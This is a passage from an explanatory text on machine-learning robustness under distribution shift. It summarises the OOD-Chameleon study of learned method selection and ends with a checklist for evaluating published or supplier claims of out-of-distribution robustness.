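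Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, asked whether a model can learn to choose a training method for a given dataset. They resampled existing datasets into hundreds of small ones that varied in size and in their amounts of spurious correlation, label shift and covariate shift. In one task, the label was whether a person's mouth was open, and the spurious feature was lipstick. They ran five methods on each dataset: ERM, Group DRO, two kinds of resampling, and a loss that demands a larger margin for rare groups. They then trained a small network to predict, from a description of each dataset, which methods would come within five points of the best.

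On new tasks made from the same celebrity photographs, the methods the selector chose had an average worst-group error of 47.7%, compared with 49.8% for the best single method and 44.9% for a perfect choice on every task. The selector thus achieved about 43% of the possible improvement over the best single method. It also beat the best single method on pictures of cats and dogs from a collection it had not seen in training, with an error of 39.0% against 40.1%. A decision tree trained for the same job did almost as well and produced readable rules. Its rules selected ERM or oversampling of small groups for mild shifts, and discarding examples from large groups for severe shifts when there was enough data.

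So the choice can be learned to some extent, but only for shifts like those in the selector's own training data. This again assumes a meta-distribution, now over whole datasets. The main experiments also needed labels for the spurious feature, used only two classes and two values of that feature, and tested on the same groups that occurred in training. Jiang and Teney leave real shifts, such as those in WILDS, to later work.

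### Judging a claim of robustness

These checks apply to a published result as well as to a supplier's claim about its model:

- Find out what the researchers held out, and whether the same unit will be new in use.
- Ask who chose the settings, and with which data. Any use of labels from the test domain makes the result an upper estimate.
- Compare the baseline with the new method. Both need the same network, pretraining, data augmentation and number of attempts, and ERM should score about as well as it does in other studies.
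- Look for a version of the new method without its main idea. If most of the gain remains, the idea is not the reason for it.
- Count the test domains and read the result for each one. A gain that comes from a single domain, or from one artificial dataset, may not recur.
- Name the shortcut that causes concern, and check that its relation to the target reverses or becomes much weaker in the test domain.
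- Ask for results by subgroup, and recompute the average with the mix of cases expected in use.
- Check a sample of the training labels, especially if the model fits all of them.
- Ask whether the pretraining data could include the test domain or something close to it.
- Prefer evidence from a benchmark with the same kind of shift over an average of many benchmarks. If none exists, a few hundred labelled cases from the place where the model will work are a better guide than a ranking.
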